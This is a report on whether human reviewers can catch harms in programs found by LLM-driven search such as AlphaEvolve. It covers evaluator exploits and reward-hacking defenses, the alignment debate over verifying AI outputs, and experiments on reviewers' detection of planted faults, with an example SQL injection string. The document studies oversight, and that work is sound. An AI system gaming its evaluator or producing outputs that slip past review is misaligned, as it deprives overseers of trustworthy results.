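# Human review of programs found by automated search: how well it detects unmodeled consequences

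## How program search works and why people read its results

Program search is an automated way of writing software. A large language model proposes a program, and a second piece of code, the evaluator, runs the program and scores it. The model then builds its next proposals from the programs with high scores. After hundreds or thousands of proposals, sometimes many more, the search returns the highest-scoring program, called the evolved program. Companies have used the method to schedule jobs in data centers, shorten walking routes in warehouses and forecast demand.

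Many evolved programs are short enough for a person to read, unlike a neural network trained for the same job. This makes human review an appealing safeguard, because someone can read the program before it is used and look for harm that the score does not measure. It is much less clear how often the reader would find such harm, which depends on the kind of harm and on how much the reader has to work out from the text.

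### The search loop

In 2022 Lehman and colleagues were already using a language model in a loop of this kind to evolve programs that control simulated robots. A year later, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described Google DeepMind's FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. AlphaEvolve, the best-known current system, builds on FunSearch. One of the problems they gave FunSearch was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must be put in a bin immediately. The aim is to use as few bins as possible.

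The person who sets up the search writes an evaluator and a seed program. For bin packing, the evaluator runs a candidate on a set of packing problems, checks that the packing is valid and returns the negative of the number of bins used, so fewer bins means a higher score. The seed was "best fit", a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. During the search, the model may rewrite only the small function that computes each bin's priority. The rest of the seed, which finds the bins with room and puts the item into the one with the highest priority, stays fixed.

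In each round, FunSearch draws two earlier programs from its archive, favoring high-scoring and short ones. It sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and asks the model to write version 2. It runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds the time or memory limit or produces invalid output. Otherwise, it stores the program in the archive with its score. The archive is divided into separate populations, called islands, to keep the search from settling too early on one idea. Periodically, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

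On the set with the largest problems in its benchmark series, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, while FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more. One of the evolved rules, six statements long, puts an item into the fullest bin only when the fit is tight. Otherwise it favors a bin that will have more space left, which avoids small gaps that no later item could fill.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, keeps this loop but extends nearly every part of it. It can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, while FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines at most. It also works on several metrics at once and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The user marks the editable regions with a pair of comments in the code. The model usually replies with a list of edits, each giving a passage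 to find and its replacement. The evaluator can start with tests that take little compute and run the more demanding ones only on promising candidates.

Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026. The customer supplies the seed and the evaluator and runs the evaluator on machines it chooses, while Google's service sends candidate programs and receives their scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Klarna, a payments company, evaluated nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. Open-source systems include OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and a collection of 121 recorded runs includes runs from both (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*).

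### What the score leaves out

A search can only improve what its evaluator can compute. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the manual for AlphaEvolve, states that software must score every candidate, so AlphaEvolve cannot work on a problem that needs a person to judge each solution. It also advises customers to use three to five metrics and to merge or drop the rest, because with too many metrics almost every program is the best at something and the search loses direction. Each evaluation should take about ten minutes or less. These limits are sensible engineering, but they force users to leave some things out of the evaluation.

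The manual offers a way to include human judgment. An expert picks the better output from each pair, and a statistical model trained to predict those choices provides the score. But the score reflects the expert's preferences only about the outputs they saw. If the expert compared schedules on a screen, their choices didn't account for the noise of the cooling fans.

An unmodeled consequence is an effect of a program that matters to people and that the evaluator does not measure. The search tends to produce some of these effects because they raise the score. Suppose the operators of a data center like to keep a tenth of their machines idle for emergencies, but the evaluator does not account for this. Idle machines lower the score for utilization, so the search will tend to favor programs that use them. Other omitted effects have no bearing on the score and turn out well or badly by chance,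 so InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* slightly overstates the problem when it warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure.

Unmodeled consequences come in four kinds, and a hypothetical data center scheduler can illustrate them all. The scheduler decides when and where each job runs, and its evaluator replays a month of old jobs and scores the average wait.

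An *evaluator exploit* is a program that scores highly without doing the intended job. If the evaluator averages wait times only over jobs that have started, the scheduler can score very highly by never starting the big ones. Real searches produce programs like this. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which stored data a language model can discard. One candidate lost the code that limited its selection, so it returned everything and earned an artificially high score.

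A program can also work on every case in the evaluator and still fail in conditions that nobody tested. For example, if the replayed month contained no power failure, a scheduler might keep sending work to a row of machines that has lost power. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports measurements of this problem in programs that schedule work on spot machines, which a cloud provider rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice. Programs evaluated on only one pattern of availability performed worse on workloads outside the evaluation, and using a more varied set of patterns reduced the problem.

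An *external side effect* is harm that a program causes, while doing its job, to something the evaluator doesn't measure. The scheduler cuts the average wait in all weather, but it does so by packing heavy jobs into one hall on hot afternoons, and that hall's cooling plant draws on the town's water supply. The people harmed are not the data center's customers, who are happy with the service.

An *interaction effect* arises only when the program runs alongside other programs, users or institutions. Suppose two companies share three sites, and each runs a scheduler that sends work to the emptiest one. Either scheduler would be harmless alone, but together they send work to the same site, overload it, and then both switch to another that is now empty. Interaction effects can also involve people. Once users learn that the scheduler favors small jobs, they will split their big jobs into pieces.

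Each of these kinds requires the evaluator's author to add something different. Counting the jobs that never started closes the exploit, and replaying a month with a power cut exposes the untested failure. Detecting the effect on water requires a new quantity in the score, so someone has to think of measuring it. Detecting the stampede between sites requires a simulation that includes the other company's scheduler, which that company may not be willing to share. The usual defenses therefore work better for some kinds than for others. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends, among other measures, blocking dangerous commands, running each function twice to compare the answers, suspecting any program that finishes in microseconds (it has probably memorized the answer), and checking the winners on data that the search never saw. These measures protect well against exploits, and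 the fresh data helps with untested conditions, but fresh data scored on the same metric will never reveal a side effect that the metric leaves out.

### Review, and what else people do with a program

Review means that a person reads a program's text to decide whether to allow its use. Engineers use the word more loosely. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, for example, lists security reviews among the tests a candidate should pass before the evaluator runs it in full. A test in the ordinary sense runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the output, and the evaluator is itself a large test. A probe is a measurement engineers add to a running program to track behavior that its score doesn't measure, such as a count of jobs that have waited more than a day. In a staged rollout, engineers install the program on a few machines, watch it, and install it on more if nothing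 goes wrong.

The greatest strength of human review is that a reader can notice a danger nobody had thought to measure, before the program has affected anything real. Tests, probes and rollouts rely on the program's behavior, so someone has to run it and, usually, decide beforehand what to look at. A reader doesn't have to do either.

People also read evolved programs for reasons that have little to do with deciding whether to approve them. Mathematicians have read FunSearch's programs to learn from them. Experts at Google examined AlphaEvolve's changes to FlashAttention, a routine used in language models, and according to Novikov and colleagues, they confirmed that the new code was correct for all possible inputs. This demanding work is closer to review, but it establishes whether the code computes the right thing, not what effects it has in the world when it runs.

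People usually review programs after the search ends, because a run yields hundreds of them, too many to read. For the same reason, *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), which reports an attempt to use OpenEvolve on a combinatorics problem, advises against any set-up that depends on manual reading during the search. *EvoMaestro* (2026), a tool for experts who supervise such searches, limits how much code they have to read. It first directs them to notable programs, then helps them compare the programs' strategies, and leaves the code for cases that need verification.

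Users decide whether anyone reads the winning program. The workflow in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* ends with the customer retrieving the best program and putting it directly into the production system, and it doesn't mention reading the program first. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a director at the software company JetBrains who describes a stricter practice: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." *SeaEvo* (2026), which proposes organizing searches around strategies written in plain language, warns that evolved programs can be unsafe outside their benchmarks and recommends human review before production use.

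### From reading to rejection

The argument for human review is that reviewers know many relevant facts that no one would think to write into a scoring function, such as that data centers use water, that customers complain, or that a neighboring system went down last spring. The evaluator contains a few metrics and some recorded data. Reviewers can apply what they know by reading the program if it is short. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, present easy inspection as an advantage of code over neural networks, and it was one reason Google chose AlphaEvolve's rule for its data centers over a system trained by reinforcement learning.

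People often discover a requirement only when they see a result that breaks it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer it to valid solutions. If mathematicians cannot write down everything they want at the first attempt, the operator of a data center is unlikely to manage it. Reading the results does catch faults. For *Vulcan* (2025), researchers evolved fifty rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), and the evaluator measured improvements of 3% to 5.1% over a simple baseline. Manual inspection then found the same fault in all fifty rules, which kept extra data on every cached object when the language model had understated how much.

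That fault was in the code, though, and the researchers knew what honest accounting looked like. A reader has to do more to recognize harm in the outside world. Suppose a food company uses FunSearch's six-statement packing rule to load trucks. To reject the rule for the right reason, a reviewer has to complete four steps.

1. She understands the text: an item goes into the fullest truck only if the fit is tight.
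2. She predicts the behavior: at any given moment, more trucks may stand half-loaded, waiting for the right item.
3. She foresees the effects in the world: the trucks wait with their doors open, and the food in them gets warm.
4. She recognizes the effects as harmful: some of that food will make people ill.

The evaluator counted trucks, so the score reflects none of this. A reviewer who fails at any of the four steps lets the rule through. If she succeeded at each step nine times in ten, given that she had succeeded at the earlier ones, she would complete all four only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). The nine in ten is an invented figure, but the same multiplication applies to any success rates.

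A reviewer who rejects every program she does not fully understand will stop some harmful ones without seeing the harm. She will also reject many good ones, and this policy does not help with programs she does understand, such as the packing rule. A competent programmer can take a few minutes to follow its six statements and work out that more trucks will stand half-loaded. Whether that matters depends on what is in the trucks, how long they wait and how hot the yard gets, and none of this information is in the program. The dispatcher has that information but may not be able to read Python.

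## What reading a program can and cannot settle in theory

Even a reader who never makes a mistake can learn only a limited amount from a program's text. This limit is easiest to see in a short, simple program, where length and difficulty can't explain what the reader misses. One example is the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers, which is three statements long and uses only school arithmetic.

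### The Borg scoring function

Borg is the system that decides which machine in a Google data center runs each job. Each job needs some processors (CPUs) and some memory. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, so any free CPUs sit idle. Engineers call such leftovers stranded resources.

According to Novikov and colleagues, Borg first works out which machines are able to run a waiting job. A scoring function then gives each of those machines a number, and Borg picks the machine with the highest number, while also weighing some other objectives. AlphaEvolve started from the function that Google was already using and tested its candidates in a simulator, on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. The function it found begins by computing how much of the machine's free CPU and free memory the job would take:

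```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
```

It then combines the two fractions into a score:

```python
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

With c for the CPU fraction and m for the memory fraction, the score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m). Take a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines with room for it:

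| Machine | Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| CPU-heavy | 16 | 16 GB | 0.125 | 0.5 | −4.875 |
| Large | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The large machine scores higher. On the CPU-heavy machine, the job would take half the memory but only an eighth of the CPUs, so m/c is 4 and c/m is 0.25, and these two terms lower that machine's score.

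This is because the sum m/c + c/m in the formula is lowest, at 2, when the two fractions are equal. They are equal when the machine's free memory and free CPUs are in the proportion the job needs (here 4 GB per CPU), so the function favors machines that match that proportion. The other part, c + m, is smaller on a machine with more room, so the function chooses the emptiest of the matching machines. Best fit, the standard packing rule, would choose the small machine instead.

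A machine whose proportions differ from the job's by a factor of more than about 3.73 scores below every perfectly matched machine that has room, even one that the job would fill completely. On a machine with room for the job, neither fraction can exceed 1, so a perfectly matched machine never scores below −4. If a machine's proportions differ from the job's by a factor r, the ratio terms add up to r + 1/r, which exceeds 4 once r is above about 3.73. The CPU-heavy machine's proportions differ by a factor of 4. If identical jobs kept arriving, six of them would fill the large and small machines before the seventh went to the CPU-heavy one.

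So a reader can work out the function's whole behavior by hand. Because the score depends on only two fractions, Novikov and colleagues can plot all of it in one square, with color showing the score.

The function is still easy to misread, because "residual" normally means what is left over, but these variables hold the share that the job would use. A reviewer who took the names literally would put the leftover fractions into the formula and get −3 for the small machine, −3.5 for the large one and about −3.7 for the CPU-heavy one. She would conclude that the function picks the small machine and packs tightly, as best fit does, which is the reverse of how it chooses among matching machines.

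Reading the code also reveals inputs that break the function. If a job requests no memory, m is zero, and Python stops with an error when it divides c by m. A job that requests no CPU fails the same way. Negative numbers are more dangerous. Suppose a machine is overcommitted and is recorded as having −1 CPUs and −4 GB free. Both fractions are then −2 and the score is +2, which beats every machine that has room. Borg's earlier check on which machines can run the job should remove this one. Novikov and colleagues rely on that check when they call the scheduling decisions effectively correct by construction, meaning that the job goes to a machine able to run it.

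### What the text leaves open

Some consequences are only partly visible in the program's text. In the three-machine example, when no jobs have arrived yet, the job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB goes to the large machine and leaves it with 6 CPUs and 24 GB. If the next job needs 8 CPUs and 32 GB, no machine can take it, although the large machine could have before the first job was placed. Best fit would have kept the large machine free.

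A careful reader can therefore predict that large jobs will sometimes wait. How often depends on the mix of jobs and the number of machines, and in a fleet of many thousands they may rarely wait. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the function recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources and had been in production for over a year by May 2025. An average over the whole fleet could improve even if large jobs waited longer.

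Other questions are further from the text, because the function receives only four numbers:

- **Load on shared hardware.** Jobs on the same machine share its disk and network connection, and machines in the same rack may share cooling. Two machines with equal free CPU and memory get equal scores, even if one of them is in a rack that is overheating.
- **Failures that strike together.** New machines are empty, so they outrank older machines with the same proportions. If an operator installs a whole row of them on one power line, the function will send much of the new work to that row, and a single fault will stop all of it.
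- **Users' reactions.** The function takes each request at face value. If the owner of the 8 GB job asks for only 2 GB, the CPU-heavy machine scores −2.25 and wins, and the job gets a machine with 14 CPUs to spare. Whether users would learn this trick, and whether Borg would stop a job that exceeded its request, depends on the users and on the rest of Borg.

The same difficulty arises in pure mathematics. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for functions that assign a rank to a singularity, a point where a geometric shape is not smooth. The paper warns that the meaning of such a function is inseparable from the test set, the features it receives, the penalties and tie-breakers in the scoring, and the rule for stopping the search. A reviewer who has the program but not the evaluator therefore lacks some of the information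 needed to interpret it.

A precise description of a program's surroundings would help a reviewer a great deal. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which tests a program search on bin packing, gives its search agent such a description. Items come in sequences of 120, with whole-number sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. The agent can then generate its own examples and experiment on them. With a similar description of Google's jobs, a reviewer could estimate how long the large ones would wait. But no one can describe as precisely how users will behave once they learn how the scheduler works.

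### Rice's theorem and programs nobody can predict

If we set aside its surroundings, we can tell everything the Borg function will compute by reading its text. This is not true of every program, and the best-known reason is a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, regardless of how the code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

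To prove the theorem, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program returns 7 for at least one input. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and returns 7 when P finishes. If P never finishes, the new program never returns anything. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes on any given input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. A similar construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

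The theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer about every program. A method can still return correct answers for many programs and "don't know" for the rest, which a reviewer can then reject. The theorem also implies nothing about any particular short program. The Borg function has no loops and does eight arithmetic operations, so it always finishes, and a reviewer can use algebra to answer any ordinary question about which machine it will rank higher.

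Once a program has a loop, however, it can be very short and readers may still be unable to work out what it will do. Consider a program that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Lothar Collatz studied this rule in the 1930s, and mathematicians still have no accepted proof that the process always stops. Computers have tried every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and all of them reached 1. The path to 1 is also hard to predict. It takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232.

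Schedulers have loops too. Borg calls the scoring function repeatedly, and each placement changes the free CPU and memory that later calls use. A reader can say exactly where the next job will go and still have little idea what the data center will look like in a month. Engineers don't need a proof that covers all time, so they can replay a month of jobs in a simulator. This answers such questions much better than reading the code, as long as the simulator includes the conditions that matter.

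### Whether checking is easier than producing

Writers on AI safety have argued for years about the more general question of whether people can safely use a machine's output if they check it first, even when the machine is better than they are at the task.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an optimistic answer in a May 2012 critique that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He distinguished "tools" from "agents". Both calculate which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows a person the action, its likely results and some alternatives, and the person decides. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route for any reason can ask for another.

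Program search provides only part of what Karnofsky had in mind for a tool of this kind. It returns a high-scoring program and its score, but his tool would also describe what the action was likely to cause. Drivers who use Google Maps can manage without such a description because they often know the area. If they remember that a bridge on the route floods, they go another way.

According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, replied that a tool would be hard to specify and make safe for much the same reasons as an agent. One of his examples was a chess computer. It can tell you to move a pawn, but its reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Evolved programs are better in one way, because the user receives a procedure she can follow, but she gets no better reason for following it. The search kept the Borg function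 because it scored well in the simulator.

*Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarizes his argument as roughly that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so powerful tools would share the problems of agents. A modest version of this applies to program search today. A search that selects strongly for a score that leaves something out can produce a bad result even if no part of the process aims for one.

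In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people cannot judge a powerful system's output by inspecting it. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking. In his view, such a system would consider options that people never think of, and its outputs would take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. If it found a plan that people could not have found, the plan would probably depend on facts they did not know.

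He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had discovered.

AlphaEvolve is far from the systems he describes, and the Borg function counts somewhat against his argument, because the search improved on a rule that Google was already using and a person can follow the result in a few minutes. But reading the function does not fully explain why favoring the emptiest matching machine strands fewer resources than the old rule did. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so the explanation must lie partly in the pattern of Google's jobs, which the program's text does not include. The function resembles the air conditioner in this respect, except that Google can look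 up its own jobs, while nobody in the thirteenth century could look up thermodynamics.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the claim that people could not check such outputs was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." He noted that he stated most of his disagreements without argument, and he supported this one only with a brief appeal to experience. He also accepted that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI maximize, so his optimism about checking does not depend on a perfect evaluator.

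Bin packing is a good example for Christiano's side. A computer can quickly confirm that no bin in a finished packing overflows and count the bins, but finding a packing that uses the fewest bins can take far longer. The question "can these items fit into ten bins?" belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes".

But program search has already used up this advantage, because the evaluator does the easy checking thousands of times before a person reads anything. The reviewer has to check whatever nobody managed to write into the evaluator, and those questions are likely to be harder to check than most. Christiano's appeal to experience may not fully apply here either, because engineers who check a new device can usually switch it on and measure it, while a reviewer who only reads a program's text can't.

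John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, rejects Christiano's view almost entirely in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways he had missed and would gladly have paid to fix. He thinks buyers don't notice such flaws because they don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to improve. This is his expectation, not the result of a survey of household goods, though he points to a long debate about portable air conditioners in which he and Christiano disagreed about how bad one common design was.

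A good objection in the discussion below Wentworth's post is that buyers don't need a flawless refrigerator, only one that makes their lives better for a reasonable amount of effort. Similarly, an evolved program can have faults and still be much better than the program it replaces. This is a fair defense of using evolved programs, but it doesn't help a reviewer find out whether one of the faults is serious.

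Another comment distinguishes outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that she feels sure about but has misjudged. The unclear ones are less risky because she can reject them or ask for an explanation. The commenter expects a good reviewer to make few confident mistakes. That may be true of ordinary bugs, but I am less confident about side effects, because a program as clear as the Borg function gives its reader no reason to ask about anything outside it.

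Christiano and Wentworth are partly talking about different tasks. Once someone asks whether the Borg function spreads jobs across more machines, a reader can answer from the text in a minute. Wentworth argues that someone has to think of the question first. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed months to discover their own hidden constraints, which supports his view that this can be hard.

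### Which harms a reader can find

Reading works best against evaluator exploits, because a reviewer who knows what a program is for can compare the text with that purpose and needs few facts about the outside world. For example, anyone who knew that the cache rule was supposed to make a selection could see that it had lost its limit and returned everything. A reviewer can also rule out some exploits. The Borg function only returns a number for each machine, so it cannot delete a job or falsify a waiting time. An exploit that depends on a quirk of the simulator is harder to spot, because the reviewer also has to read the simulator, which may be far longer than the program. Even so, Christiano's claim holds up well for most exploits.

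Reading a program can partly show how it will behave under untested conditions. By checking each division in the Borg function, a reader can list the inputs that would make it fail, including some that never occurred in the recorded jobs. An engineer who knows Borg can then say whether any job can request zero memory. Neither task requires unusual foresight. If a problem builds up over thousands of placements, though, they will learn more by running the program under the new conditions.

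Finding external side effects depends much more on what the reader already knows. Because the function favors the emptiest matching machine, it tends to spread jobs out, leaving fewer machines completely idle. If an operator switches off idle machines at night to save electricity, it may have to leave more of them on with this function, and the nearby power station will then burn more fuel. A reviewer who knows about the nightly shutdown can work this out quickly, but one who doesn't could reread the three statements many times without finding the problem. Yudkowsky is right here that inspecting the output is not enough, even though the program is simple and not superhuman. But the missing fact is ordinary, and someone who works for the operator probably knows it.

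To predict an interaction effect, a reviewer may need facts that another organization holds. If two companies ran the Borg function on the same pool of machines, both copies would rank the same machine highest and could start a stampede like the one between the shared sites. Each company's reviewer could read the function correctly and still miss this, because nothing in the text shows that a second copy is running.

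Even after a failure, it can be hard to tell which part caused it. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of a product. If the product fails, the worker who made one connector would need a large and expensive investigation to find out whether his part was to blame.

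## Experiments on how many faults reviewers find

Theory can show which harms a careful reader could find in a program's text, but not how many of them real readers actually find. To measure this, researchers plant a fault in a program, give the program to people who don't know about the fault, and count how many report it.

Researchers have mostly run these experiments on human-written code, not evolved programs, and many of the faults they plant are security weaknesses. These are a reasonable stand-in for some unmodeled consequences, because a program with a security weakness can do its job and pass all its tests while allowing something else that causes harm. The programs are about a hundred to a few hundred lines long, and AlphaEvolve can also produce programs of this length.

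### Reviewers working without help

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience to review small programs, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. Each program had 75 to 528 lines and one to seven planted faults, and the reviewers could run it and its tests. In the 24 reviews done without automated help, developers took 42 minutes on average and found a median of half the planted faults.

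About 70% of the planted faults, such as duplicated passages or comments that didn't match the code, only made the code harder to maintain. The rest were errors in what the program did. For example, a program meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8. The 50% detection rate therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers find harmful behavior.

In a 2013 experiment that dealt only with security, researchers hired 30 developers to read through a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit). None of the developers found all seven, and more experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparently better reviewers may just have been more willing to report problems.

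### A familiar fault and an unfamiliar one

Detection rates depend heavily on whether reviewers have seen the fault before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested this with two faults that both arise because the program accepts what a user types without checking it.

The researchers recruited 146 people through web forums, social media and their own contacts. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of Java code that managed employees' vacations, without being told that the study was about security.

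For 80 of the participants, the code had a fault called SQL injection. It built a database query by pasting in whatever the user gave as an employee number, roughly like this:

```java
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

If a user enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of a number, the query's condition becomes true for every employee, so the database returns all of them. Textbooks have used this attack as an example for years, and a well-known web comic made a joke of it.

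The other 66 participants reviewed code that accepted a whole number without checking whether it was negative. A negative number benefited the user in a way the company would not want. In a vacation system, for instance, a request for minus five days off might add five days to the employee's allowance. Understanding this fault takes no more expertise than understanding the other one, and arguably less, but it has no famous example.

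In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked negative number. One participant called the SQL injection "literally school example of SQL Injection".

Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number found it, so 45 of the original 66 never did.

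Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, because about half of each group (49% and 56%) found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted in both versions. But that bug may have led some reviewers to stop looking. Eight of those who missed the negative number said they had mistaken the bug for the vulnerability.

The negative number is the closest of these faults to an unmodeled consequence. To notice it, a reviewer has to imagine a user doing something the code's author never intended, much as a reviewer of the data center scheduler has to imagine users splitting big jobs into small ones. Noticing the negative number is easier, because everything the reviewer needs to know is on the screen.

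### What the eightfold effect means

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether instructions could improve detection. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. They told participants to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, which put them in much the same position as someone reading an evolved program after automated evaluation.

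The code had two faults. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file, where anyone with access could read them. The program also hashed stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. One got no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and read a definition of a vulnerability. One of these three also received a general checklist with 22 questions, and another received a short one with only the seven questions that applied to this code. Both checklists included a question that pointed to each fault.

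| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. This figure compares odds, not probabilities. The odds here are the number of reviewers who found at least one of the two faults divided by the number who found neither. Without instructions, 8 reviewers found at least one and 25 found neither, so the odds were 0.32. In the other three groups together, 84 found at least one and 33 found neither, so the odds were about 2.5, eight times as high. The probability of finding at least one fault tripled, from 24% to 72%.

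A threefold rise from one short instruction is still a large effect. For the password in the log, the rise was about fifteenfold, but the starting rate of 3% is based on a single person and could easily have been a few points higher or lower.

It is also more than most companies could gain by adding reviewers. At the rates in the table, if ten people reviewed the code without instructions, the chance that at least one of them would notice the password in the log would be about one in four. If three people reviewed it after being told to look for security problems, the chance would be above four in five. Both estimates assume that the reviewers work independently, and the first again depends on that one person.

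Many of the reviewers, then, were able to find these faults but weren't looking for them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 people who review code. Only 9 mentioned security when asked what kinds of issues they focused on, but after the survey mentioned vulnerabilities, 111 said that they always considered security. Some may have been telling the researchers what sounded right, but the experiment also suggests that people care about security and don't think of it until someone mentions it.

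This result is discouraging for the review of evolved programs. The person who asked for a security review already knew that security mattered. An unmodeled consequence is often an effect that nobody has identified, so nobody can tell a reviewer to look for it specifically. The reviewer of the truck-loading rule is therefore more like the participants with no instructions, who found the password in the log 3% of the time.

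The result also has a more hopeful reading, because the instruction named only the broad category that the two faults belonged to, not the faults themselves. Companies that don't yet know a program's side effects could likewise ask reviewers to look for anything that might harm people outside the company, or anything that might go wrong if a competitor ran the same program.

I expect such prompts to help, but less than the security prompt did, because "security" reminds programmers of a long list of faults they have already studied, and most have no comparable list for "harm to people outside the company". Even the security prompt worked badly when the fault was not on the list. Only 13% of the people who missed the negative number found it on the second attempt, although they knew they were looking for a vulnerability.

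The checklists were meant to supply the list, but surprisingly they didn't help. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions correctly. One of them thought at the time that MD5 was a good choice, so they would have confidently answered yes if asked whether the program used a safe method. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For the MD5 fault, the results are consistent with the short checklist raising the detection rate by as much as 28 percentage points or lowering it by about 13.

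A further problem with a checklist for evolved programs is that its writer would have to think of the water supply or the open truck doors in advance, and if she did, she could often add them to the evaluator instead.

### Seeing how a simple model works

The case for reviewing evolved programs depends on the assumption that people notice more mistakes when they can see how a system works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, including the weight given to each fact, while others saw only the predicted price.

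Participants who saw the formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's price. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded people, who then paid less attention to whether the apartment was unusual.

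These participants were not programmers, and they were judging single predictions, not deciding whether to install a program. A reviewer also always sees the program's text, since that is what she reviews. Still, the result separates two abilities, because the formula made people better at predicting what the model would do but did not help them spot problems. Someone who has just worked out how the Borg function ranks machines may mistake that understanding for a finished review.

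### When a language model comments first

Companies that use program search already have a language model, so they might naturally ask it to comment on the winning program before a person reads it. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues shows how such comments affect the reviewer. Besides the 24 unaided reviews, they collected 24 in which the developer began with comments from ChatGPT (then running GPT-4).

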